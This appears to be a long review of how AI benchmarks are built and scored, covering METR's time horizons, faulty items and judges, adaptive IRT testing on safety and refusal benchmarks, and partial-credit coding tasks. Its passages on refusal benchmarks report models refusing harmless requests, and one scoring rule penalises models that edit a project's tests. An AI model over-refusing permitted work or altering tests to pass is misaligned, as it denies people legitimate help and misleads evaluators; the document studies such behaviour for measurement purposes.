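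Cotra, who works at METR, raises a harder problem. A one-hour debugging job is difficult to split among several people because each step depends on the last, but a team can usually divide up a month-long software project and finish it sooner. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. If most month-long projects are mostly bundles of shorter jobs, a model that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any size, and longer tasks would stop being harder in the way the method requires. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully hold, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a whole team would need, which would at least stop divisible work from counting as long.

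### The harder set of November 2026

METR published an update with harder tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that models' abilities in AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some of the new tasks are "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months, and *METR Time Horizons* gives about 4 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

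In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing a single noisy estimate, for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, though she thought METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure a horizon that long.

METR would also have to time any longer tasks it added. If it relied on experts' guesses for many of them, its estimates of their length could easily be off by a factor of three or four. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, an error that large is equivalent to six to eight months of progress.

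The update also includes open-ended tasks, whose answers no program can check. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

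Tasks like these leave models more room to improve than the software tasks now do, and they come closer to testing the judgement that AI research demands. But when every design is rated "not useful", the ratings separate the models no better than perfect scores would. Only a finer scale can show whether one model's rejected designs are better than another's. Ratings on a finer scale would still depend on the people who give them, and they would not convert into hours of human work as a pass on a timed task does.

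## Items no model passes because the item is faulty

Claude Opus 4.6 never solved five of METR's longest software tasks. The tasks may be too hard for the model, but it would also fail every time if the checking program rejected correct work. The difference matters because a faulty item stays misleading even after stronger models arrive, when a hard item would become useful. The fault can be in the answer key, the wording, or the program or judge that marks the replies.

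### How a wrong answer key rewards weak models

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a computer security question from MMLU that asks which of four terms is not a classic security property. The right answer is "correctness", but the answer key lists "availability". If strong models chose "correctness" 97% of the time and each of the other options 1% of the time, they would score 1% on this question, while weak models guessing blindly would score 25%.

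| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right answer | 25% | 97% |
| Pass according to the faulty key | 25% | 1% |

About five of twenty weak models pass the item, and probably none of twenty strong ones do. The item has negative discrimination, meaning that the chance of passing falls as ability rises. If the weak models have an ability of −1 and the strong ones +1, the two-parameter curve through these points has a discrimination of a = −1.75. Fisher information depends on a², so this item gets the same value as a sound one with a = +1.75, even though passing it raises a model's total score while indicating lower ability.

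Researchers who select items by information need to check the sign of the discrimination parameter, a, but some fitting methods hide it. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior for a, which allows only positive values. A reversed item in their data would probably appear to have a discrimination close to zero.

The fault is also harder to see without weak models. If only twelve strong models answer the security question, there is an 89% chance that all of them fail, which would make the item look extremely hard. If a question has no answer options, a wrong key can go unnoticed whichever models are tested. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four girls raised a total of $2,180, but the key lists $2,280 because its author added a wrong figure. Hardly any model would arrive at $2,280 by guessing, so weak models fail along with strong ones.

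### Finding faults from response patterns

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summing up a model's performance in one average score. If that score captures everything the items measure, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. They use three signals to find items that break this pattern:

- the average tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly the traits behind two pass-or-fail results are related
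- the scalability coefficient, which compares an item's associations with all the other items to what chance would produce
- the item-total correlation, between results on the item and models' total scores

They applied the method to HELM's results for nine benchmarks, each with 40 to 91 models. Four were parts of MMLU, and the others were GSM8K, MedQA (medical exams), OpenbookQA (common-sense science), ThaiExam and AIR-Bench. On each benchmark, experts reviewed the fifty items with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of AIR-Bench's original authors.

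The experts judged 42 of the 50 items (84%) faulty on the benchmark with the most confirmed faults. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% for all nine benchmarks together, but the paper says "up to 84%", so the overall rate must be lower.

These rates mean little unless we know how common faults are among items the method did not flag. GSM8K allows a rough comparison. Truong and colleagues had people inspect its first hundred questions, and about thirty were faulty, nearly all because of the automatic scoring. On one question, for example, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". If those hundred are typical, a reviewer who picked fifty GSM8K questions at random would find about fifteen faulty ones.

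The signals also depend on most items being sound. In an early draft of the paper, Truong and colleagues simulated a benchmark with discriminations spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about half of the items were reversed. Tetrachoric correlation and scalability did no better than chance at finding the reversed items, because each item correlated positively with about half of the others and negatively with the rest. Only the fitted IRT discrimination found them reliably.

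Correcting faulty items can change a ranking considerably when most models score near the ceiling. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second highest after other researchers revised the benchmark.

### Signed isotonic R²

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, March 2026) proposes a score for finding faulty items that does not assume a particular curve. For each pair of items, the researchers predict results on the second item from results on the first, using the best-fitting function that never decreases. They calculate R², the share of the second item's variance that the function explains, and give it a plus or minus sign depending on whether results on the two items rise together. An item's score is the average of these signed values over its pairs, and reviewers start with the lowest scores.

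The method is less novel than it sounds for items that models can only pass or fail, because the function then has only two values, and R² for two positively correlated items is the square of their ordinary correlation. The extra flexibility matters mainly for items with partial credit.

Hardy and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. A random ordering scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

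| Signal | MMLU school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary correlation between items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Item's correlation with the rest of the test | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| IRT discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

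The new signal was clearly better than tetrachoric correlation on school mathematics. On GSM8K and the five MMLU subjects, the best older signals were as good or slightly better. The new signal's large lead on human tests comes from two tests with only 31 and 20 items, and the 31-item test had only one faulty item. The new signal also stayed among the best in repeated trials with just 50 models and 200 items, a more realistic setting for AI benchmarks.

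All of these AUCs may be too high. Some of the fault labels come from Truong and colleagues, whose experts reviewed items that tetrachoric correlation had flagged. A faulty item that this measure missed could therefore have gone unreviewed and been counted as sound, which favours any signal based on correlations.

### Difficulty and faults in 41,871 items

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, tried to estimate faults directly with a fourth IRT parameter. They examined 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Their formula is

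P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the guessing rate and d, which they call feasibility, is the highest chance of passing that any model can reach. A sound item should have a d near 1. An item with a wrong key or missing information should have a low d, because even a perfect model would often fail it.

No benchmark did well on every measure. Zhou and colleagues found the lowest average feasibility in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of science questions, and attribute it to flawed question design. They also found unusually high guessing rates on many items, a possible sign that models had seen the answers in training. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0, so the researchers conclude that the benchmarks are too easy for those models.

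The evidence for faulty items is weak, because the study used only 12 models and a low d is hard to distinguish from a high b. For example, if a = 1 and guessing plays no part, a model with an ability of 3 has about a 10% chance of passing either a sound item with b = 5.2 or a faulty item with b = 0 and d = 0.1. A model with an ability of 7 would pass the sound item 86% of the time and the faulty one only 10% of the time, but no such model was available.

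The published rankings suggest that the fit confused hard items with faulty ones. The benchmarks that rank highest for difficulty rank lowest for feasibility, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Hard subjects may have more faulty questions, but the fit could also have attributed failures on hard items to faults in the items. That would help explain why so few items seemed difficult for the best models.

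### Why correlations cannot settle unanimous failures

An item that every model fails has zero variance, and correlation-based signals need variance. The item-total correlation, for example, is

r = Cov(X, S)/(σ_X σ_S)

where X stands for the results on the item, S for the total scores, and σ_X and σ_S for their standard deviations. If every model fails the item, both Cov(X, S) and σ_X are zero, so r is 0/0 and has no value. Hardy and colleagues set the sign to zero in such cases. A sound but very hard item then gets the same score as a broken one, and so does an item that every model passes.

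To find out whether an item that no model passes is faulty, someone has to inspect it or show that it has a solution. Human teams had already solved Cybench's hacking challenges in competition, but METR has no usable human times for many of its longest tasks.

A known solution is convincing evidence that an item can be solved only if the solver had the same information as the model. For example, SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, gives the model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to check the model's change to the code. A human programmer's fix passes the tests for every problem, but the project's developers wrote those tests with that fix in mind.

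### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-benchVerified. Scores rose quickly at first, but the best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

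| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a model can write a working solution and still fail because it used a different name. In another, the tests check all three bugs that the original fix dealt with, but the description covers only one.

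If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Much of the apparent room for improvement was therefore not real. But 56 of the audited problems seemed sound, so deleting every problem that o3 struggled with would have removed many of the items best suited to testing stronger models.

The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is uncertain. The 82 known faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. The 362 problems the audit did not cover could have different faults, such as tests that accept incomplete work.

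Some models did pass faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the description does not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Scores on such problems vary between models again, but partly because of what the models saw in training. If stronger models have also memorized more, results on a faulty problem can even correlate well with total scores, and the statistical signals then do not reveal the fault.

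OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

By then the best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers had called 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482 others, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Some of those 249 tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions, so a faulty item can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

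Both errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is. In a rule-out test, that underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

### Faulty items and faulty judges in safety benchmarks

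AIR-Bench is the only general safety test among the benchmarks in these studies of item quality. Truong and colleagues had AIR-Bench results from 41 models, fewer than the 60 to 80 they recommend. One of its faulty prompts uses heavy slang to ask for a comic-book character, a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. If a model doesn't know that "bird" can mean a woman, it writes about an actual bird, avoids the stereotype and scores better. Weaker language skills therefore help a model pass this item, just as blind guessing helped on the wrongly keyed security question.

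However, a sound item on a safety benchmark can also show a negative correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a few harmless requests in a benchmark of mostly harmful ones could look reversed.

Stewart and colleagues may have run into a similar problem when they compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench. Models with the same overall tendency to refuse still differed by developer on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models separately on each type of request. The items may therefore have looked suspicious only because one score combined several traits, but the researchers could not rule out real differences between the developers' models on particular types of request.

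Most refusal benchmarks have no answer key, but a faulty judge can distort their scores as a wrong key does on other benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports error rates for a group of automatic judges on replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The judges passed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At these error rates, a model that always replied safely would be expected to score only 62%, and one that replied safely 90% of the time would be expected to score about 58%. MLCommons warns against treating its rates of unsafe replies as precise.

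Language models can judge other material much more accurately. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that process audio, compared a language model's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged 43 of 314 safe replies (14%) as unsafe and passed three of 186 unsafe replies (2%) as safe.

A judge can make an item look impossible by marking safe replies as unsafe, and its average error rate does not show how many items this affects. If the MLCommons judges' false alarms fell at random, ten models that all replied safely to a prompt would all fail it only about once in 16,000 prompts. But the judge in *SARSteer* tended to flag safe replies because of their topic. Such a judge could fail every model on the same prompt even if all their replies were safe, and the prompt would look like the hardest in the benchmark. To find these cases, people have to read the replies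 to the prompts that every model fails. Some cases will still be in doubt, because trained annotators also disagree about replies to jailbreak prompts.

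## Choosing the most informative items for each model

Even in a benchmark without faulty items, a tester could predict most of a given model's results. Adaptive testing skips the predictable items. A program chooses each item based on the model's previous answers, giving a harder one after a pass and an easier one after a fail. Many standardized tests for people work this way.

### Three steps of an adaptive test

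The program needs each item's difficulty b and discrimination a, which researchers estimate beforehand from other models' answers. It then runs a short loop:

1. Start from a guess at the model's ability, usually the average, θ = 0.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and give the model the item with the most.
3. Grade the answer as a pass or a fail.
4. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far, and return to step 2.

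The loop ends after a set number of items, or once the standard error of θ is small enough. Spagliardi and colleagues update the estimate with the same equation as for a full benchmark, Σa(x − P) = θ, but sum only over the items answered so far. They assume that abilities follow a bell curve, which adds 1 to the total information, so the standard error is 1/√(1 + ΣI).

Suppose the benchmark has only six items. The table gives each item's information at the four estimates that the program reaches.

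| Item | a | b | At θ = 0 | At θ = 0.49 | At θ = 1.12 | At θ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | **0.56** | used | used | used |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.78** | used | used |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | **0.37** | used |
| 6 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The program begins with item 3, and the model passes. The new estimate solves 1.5(1 − σ(1.5θ)) = θ, which gives θ = 0.49. Item 4 is now the most informative. The model passes that too, and the estimate rises to 1.12. The model then fails item 5, and the estimate drops to 1.00. The standard error starts at 1.00 and falls to 0.82, 0.66 and 0.61 after the three items.

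A fourth item would lower it only to about 0.60, because the three unused items are all far from the model's level. One new item with b = 1 and a = 1.5 would add more information than those three combined.

If the model had failed item 3, its estimate would have been −0.49 and item 2 would have come next. Weak and strong models therefore take different tests, and both tend to pass about half of their items. Testers have to compare the models' estimates of θ rather than their pass rates, because passing five of ten hard items is a better result than passing five of ten easy ones. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) similarly notes that average scores on subsets of a benchmark depend partly on how hard the chosen questions are.

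A fixed short test avoids this complication by giving every model the same items, but those items have to suit models of every ability. For a model at θ = 1, items 2, 3 and 4 would give a total information of 1.44, compared with 1.67 from the three items above. For a model at θ = −2, they would give 0.45, compared with 0.69 from an adaptive test using items 3, 2 and 1.

### From fixed short tests to Fluid Benchmarking

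Researchers first shortened tests of general ability, mainly to save money. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU from about 14,000 items to 100. It grouped items with similar IRT parameters, chose one item from each group and weighted it by the size of its group. A model's full score could then be estimated from its results on the 100 items, with an average error of about two percentage points.

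Part of that estimate comes from filling in the missing results. Maia Polo and colleagues use IRT to estimate the probability that the AI model would pass each of the roughly 13,900 items it wasn't tested on, then add these probabilities to the passes they observed. More than 99% of the entries in the total are therefore predictions, which are wrong if the IRT model is wrong, so the researchers average this figure with the plain weighted score. They also tried adaptive selection on MMLU, which reduced the error further but took more than five minutes to run.

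In 2025, Kipnis and colleagues introduced metabench, which reduces six capability benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items, according to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Like tinyBenchmarks, it gives every model the same short test.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, made the selection adaptive. They estimated item parameters from 102 models' results on six benchmarks, then used the loop above to test copies of six other models saved at 61 to 94 points during training. They measured how well results on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another that tests the same skill, and how much the results varied from one saved copy to the next. The table shows both measures for 100 items per benchmark, where lower is better.

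| Method | Error in predicted rank | Noise between saved copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain score | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in predicted rank comes from replacing the plain score with an ability estimate, which helps even when items are chosen at random. Adaptive selection mainly reduces noise. The number of items needed also varied widely. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test at a set level of precision, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

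Adaptive selection also avoided most faulty items. A random set of 100 MMLU questions averaged 0.75 mislabelled ones, while an adaptive set averaged 0.01. Items with a wrong answer key tend to get a discrimination near zero, so the program rarely chooses them. This would not work for faulty items that strong models have memorized.

Fluid Benchmarking can make a benchmark useful for longer. In the last 30% of one model's training, its score on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a common-sense test, no longer rose, but its estimated ability based on 500 adaptively chosen items kept improving until the end. HellaSwag still had plenty of items hard enough for that model, but the many easy items in a random sample hid its improvement.

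### Six items from AIR-Bench

Spagliardi and colleagues adapted Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten models in the same order as the full benchmark. The table shows the shortest adaptive test that reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and how two alternatives did with the same number of items. They built the fixed test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduced the calibration models' combined standard errors.

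| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

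Six AIR-Bench items can't rank models finely, because six passes or fails can lead to at most 2⁶ = 64 different ability estimates, too few to give each of the 82 models its own place. The advantage over random selection also nearly disappears by 38 items, when adaptive selection reached 0.94 and random selection 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items, so the program soon uses them up.

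A high rank correlation can also hide errors that matter to a buyer. If a short test of ten models swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, every model would be in the wrong place and the correlation would still be 0.94. Ten randomly chosen models usually include some very weak ones, which are easy to place, so the study does not show that six items could rank ten leading models.

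On SafetyBench, adaptive selection beat random selection at first but then stopped improving. With 19 items, IRT-based selection reached about 0.71 and random selection only 0.46. With 68 items, both were at 0.70, and random selection passed 0.90 at about 556 items. One possible cause is that the calibration used only 19 of the 29 models, with the other ten set aside. Many of the items that seemed best may have shown high discrimination by chance.

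The program may also have chosen items that were too alike. When Spagliardi and colleagues built a fixed test with items drawn evenly from four levels of difficulty, it reached 0.84 with 68 items, well above both adaptive and random selection. Some variety therefore seems to help.

They suggest checking how much the items' discriminations vary before deciding whether adaptive testing is worthwhile, but their results support this rule only weakly. The discriminations vary least on SimpleSafetyTests, where adaptive selection had a large advantage, and almost the most on SafetyBench, where it eventually did much worse than the alternative.

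### Ten items from three refusal benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on more models, using three quarters of their cohort each time and testing on the rest. They judged short tests mainly by how accurately the tests estimated a model's full score. Ten adaptively chosen items from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard gave estimates with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The adaptive tests used 1% to 3% of the items, and their model rankings correlated with the full-benchmark rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

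With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. This is probably because a full score counts every item equally, so it also reflects behaviour that θ doesn't capture. A large random sample includes items that measure this behaviour, while an adaptive test concentrates on items that track θ.

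The two studies' HarmBench results could both be right, although they seem to disagree. Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection even with nine items, but they compared rankings, while the 18% to 34% refers to errors in scores. The studies also used different models and versions of HarmBench.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three traits they had found, using 75 of more than 5,000 items in total.

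| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the most informative items improved the rankings most for truthfulness and hardly at all for contextual harm. In their post, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That can't be right, because errors so small would give correlations above 0.99. The errors are more likely about five percentage points of score.

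Changing what the test was meant to estimate made a bigger difference than any method of choosing items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks, the model ranking from 25 random items had a correlation of only 0.65 with the full ranking. The correlation rose to 0.82 after they reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models that do well on the other refusal tests tend to do badly.

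The reversed average gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests. It measures strictness consistently, so it is easy to estimate from a few items, but few developers would want to maximize it. A developer who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones should estimate the two behaviors separately.

### What a short test leaves out

Both safety studies count a short test as successful if it reproduces the full benchmark's result, so a successful short test also has the full benchmark's flaws. For example, ten HarmBench items can't distinguish good judgement from a readiness to refuse any better than the full set can. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

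A short test can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a new model fails ten of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items for reasons unrelated to its general tendency to refuse, such as a gap in its training on one kind of fraud. If those ten are scattered at random, a six-item test has about a 1% chance of including any of them. The test can't include any item that every calibration model passed, because researchers discard those items before choosing the six.

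Models with equal ability estimates can still behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of models in their cohort of 134, and a 40-item test could separate 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark. The test could not separate the other 41 pairs on any of the eight benchmarks, yet half of those pairs had different results on at least 1,052 items. Some of those differences are noise, since models do not always repeat their answers, but a buyer choosing between two such models would still want to know which requests each one gets wrong.

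A short test also has too few items to certify that a model meets a minimum standard. Even if ten items were a random sample of requests, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Models stronger than the calibration cohort

Adaptive selection can only choose from existing items. In the six-item example, models with abilities of 6 and 9 would each pass all six items at least 95% of the time. When both passed every item, they would get the same estimate, about 1.9, regardless of the order of the items.

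Very hard items may not help until someone recalibrates them. If no calibration model solved an item, its fitted difficulty is about the same as that of every other unsolved item. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a new, stronger model will soon reach these items. However, the program cannot distinguish the moderately hard ones from the extremely hard ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the parameters with results from newer models.

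Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a full score from at most 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. They included the method behind tinyBenchmarks but not adaptive selection. When they divided the models at random into a calibration group and a test group, the tinyBenchmarks method reduced the average error by 30% compared with the plain score on random items. A simpler method, which chooses items at random and fits a regression from the results on those items to the full score, reduced it by 37%.

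When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt calibrated on weaker models and tested on the strongest, most of the methods no longer beat the average score on a random sample of items. One method, which uses predictions only to correct that average, still helped a little. The regression works because similar models fail similar items, and a model much better than its predecessors may not follow that pattern.

Maia Polo and colleagues had reported that their short tests still worked on newer models. The two findings are compatible because Maia Polo's team split the models by date, and many new models on a public leaderboard are no stronger than the old ones. They too expected errors if capabilities rose quickly, and advised replacing the chosen items periodically.

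Recalibration reduces the amount of work saved, since someone has to run the full benchmark on new models. A developer who wants items that separate the strongest models would ideally calibrate on those models alone, but there may be only a dozen of them, and Jiang and colleagues found that the faster fitting methods can be unreliable with small groups. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* proposes training a model to predict difficulty from a question's text, which would make calibration less work. Developers would still need to check the predictions against answers from the strongest models.

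### When the savings are worth it

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT-based selection for benchmarks that testers will use repeatedly on many models, especially if each answer is expensive to collect or grade. For a single evaluation or a small benchmark, they advise running every item. They prefer adaptive tests when accuracy per item matters most, and fixed tests when testers want simplicity and direct comparisons between models.

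Fonseca Rivera and colleagues see frequent checks during development as the main use. A developer could run a short test after each change to a model's training or system prompt, or after compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. Missing a rare failure in such a check matters less if the developer still runs the full benchmark before release.

The cost of a full run varies widely. The two multiple-choice benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues ran themselves have 12,708 items in total but cost only about $3.50 per model, so a shorter test would save very little. Maia Polo and colleagues cite a cost of more than $10,000 to run one model through the full HELM suite. Savings could be large for tests in which an agent works for hours on each task, but Spagliardi and colleagues studied only single replies and left agents to future work.

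## Writing new items that still separate strong models

Adaptive testing can't tell two models apart if both pass every item in the benchmark. Someone then has to write harder items, as METR did for its task suite, or score the existing ones more finely. It is easy to write items that current models fail, but much harder to write items that give meaningful results and will still separate models a year later.

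### Partial credit and repeated runs

A pass-or-fail score wastes information when nearly every attempt fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), a coding benchmark, gives partial credit instead. Each of its 100 tasks is a change request that an experienced engineer wrote for a real codebase. The engineer also wrote a solution and a list of weighted criteria, most of which a program can check.

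If the criteria have weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a model earns cᵢ (from 0 to 1) on each, its score is normally Σwᵢcᵢ. But if the model's change lacks something the engineer marked as essential, the score can't exceed a cap such as 0.6. On some tasks, the score drops to zero if the model breaks a basic rule, for instance by editing the project's own tests. With a cap of 0.6, work that meets criteria worth 0.8 can score 0.8, 0.6 or 0.

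Seven models attempted each task five times.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
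| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Pass-or-fail scoring would put the bottom four models between 1% and 4%. With partial credit, they score between 32% and 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. Of the 699 model-task pairs (Gemini had no valid run on one task), only 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned none on any run, so the scores for almost all pairs could still rise or fall.

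Partial credit also changes what the score measures. DeepSeek produced 15 complete solutions and Qwen five, yet Qwen has a slightly higher average score. A buyer who can only use finished work might prefer DeepSeek, though with so few complete solutions, the difference in their number may be luck.

Repeating the runs did little to improve the ranking. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that another five runs on the same tasks would move a model's score by at most two points, while a different set of 100 tasks could move it by three to five. Spending the money for repeats on new tasks instead would improve the ranking more.

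Repeated runs do show how consistent a model is. The top two models are statistically tied on average, but Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 80.9% to 71.4% when only the best of five runs counts. GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it solved in every run, but this is weak evidence that it is more consistent. Both models solved the same four tasks every time. Of the rest, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 every time and Opus 5.5 solved 5, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Better evidence is that GPT-6 Astra's scores on a given task varied only about half as much as Opus 5.5's.

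The benchmark separates the leading models more widely than its closest rival, DeepSWE, which is also a set of original coding tasks. Four of these models are within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE but span 34.8 points on this benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in scoring, tools and tasks, so partial credit may not be the main reason for the wider spread. The researchers also chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% does not estimate how much of an engineer's ordinary work it can do.

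### Filtering items against a panel of models

Some benchmark makers use models to help select items. For SSPBench Safety, a benchmark of harmful requests, QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, uses one model to write candidate prompts and another to discard the unclear or trivial ones. QCRI then runs the rest on a panel of models and removes prompts that all of them refuse or all of them answer. It also prefers prompts that would make the ranking more decisive, and drops any that closely resemble published ones.

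This removes zero-variance items by design, but it distorts the scores. Suppose a panel of three models, A, B and C, receives 1,000 candidate prompts. All three refuse 940 and all three answer ten, so 50 prompts remain. Model D comes out later, so it was not on the panel.

| Model | Harmful answers, all 1,000 prompts | Harmful answers, remaining 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (2%) | 10 (20%) |
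| B | 30 (3%) | 20 (40%) |
| C | 40 (4%) | 30 (60%) |
| D | 20 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The filter kept the order of A, B and C and made the gaps between them easy to see. It also multiplied their failure rates by ten or more, so a reader who takes the 60% literally will think model C is far less safe than it is.

Model D shows why the remaining items work better for the panel than for its successors. D gives as many harmful answers as A, but the prompts that trigger them are scattered at random, so only about one is among the 50 remaining items. D therefore appears to give only a tenth as many harmful answers as A. The filter deleted the other 19 prompts because the older models all handled them the same way. A real successor would probably share some of A's weaknesses, especially if it came from the same developer, so the distortion would usually be smaller.

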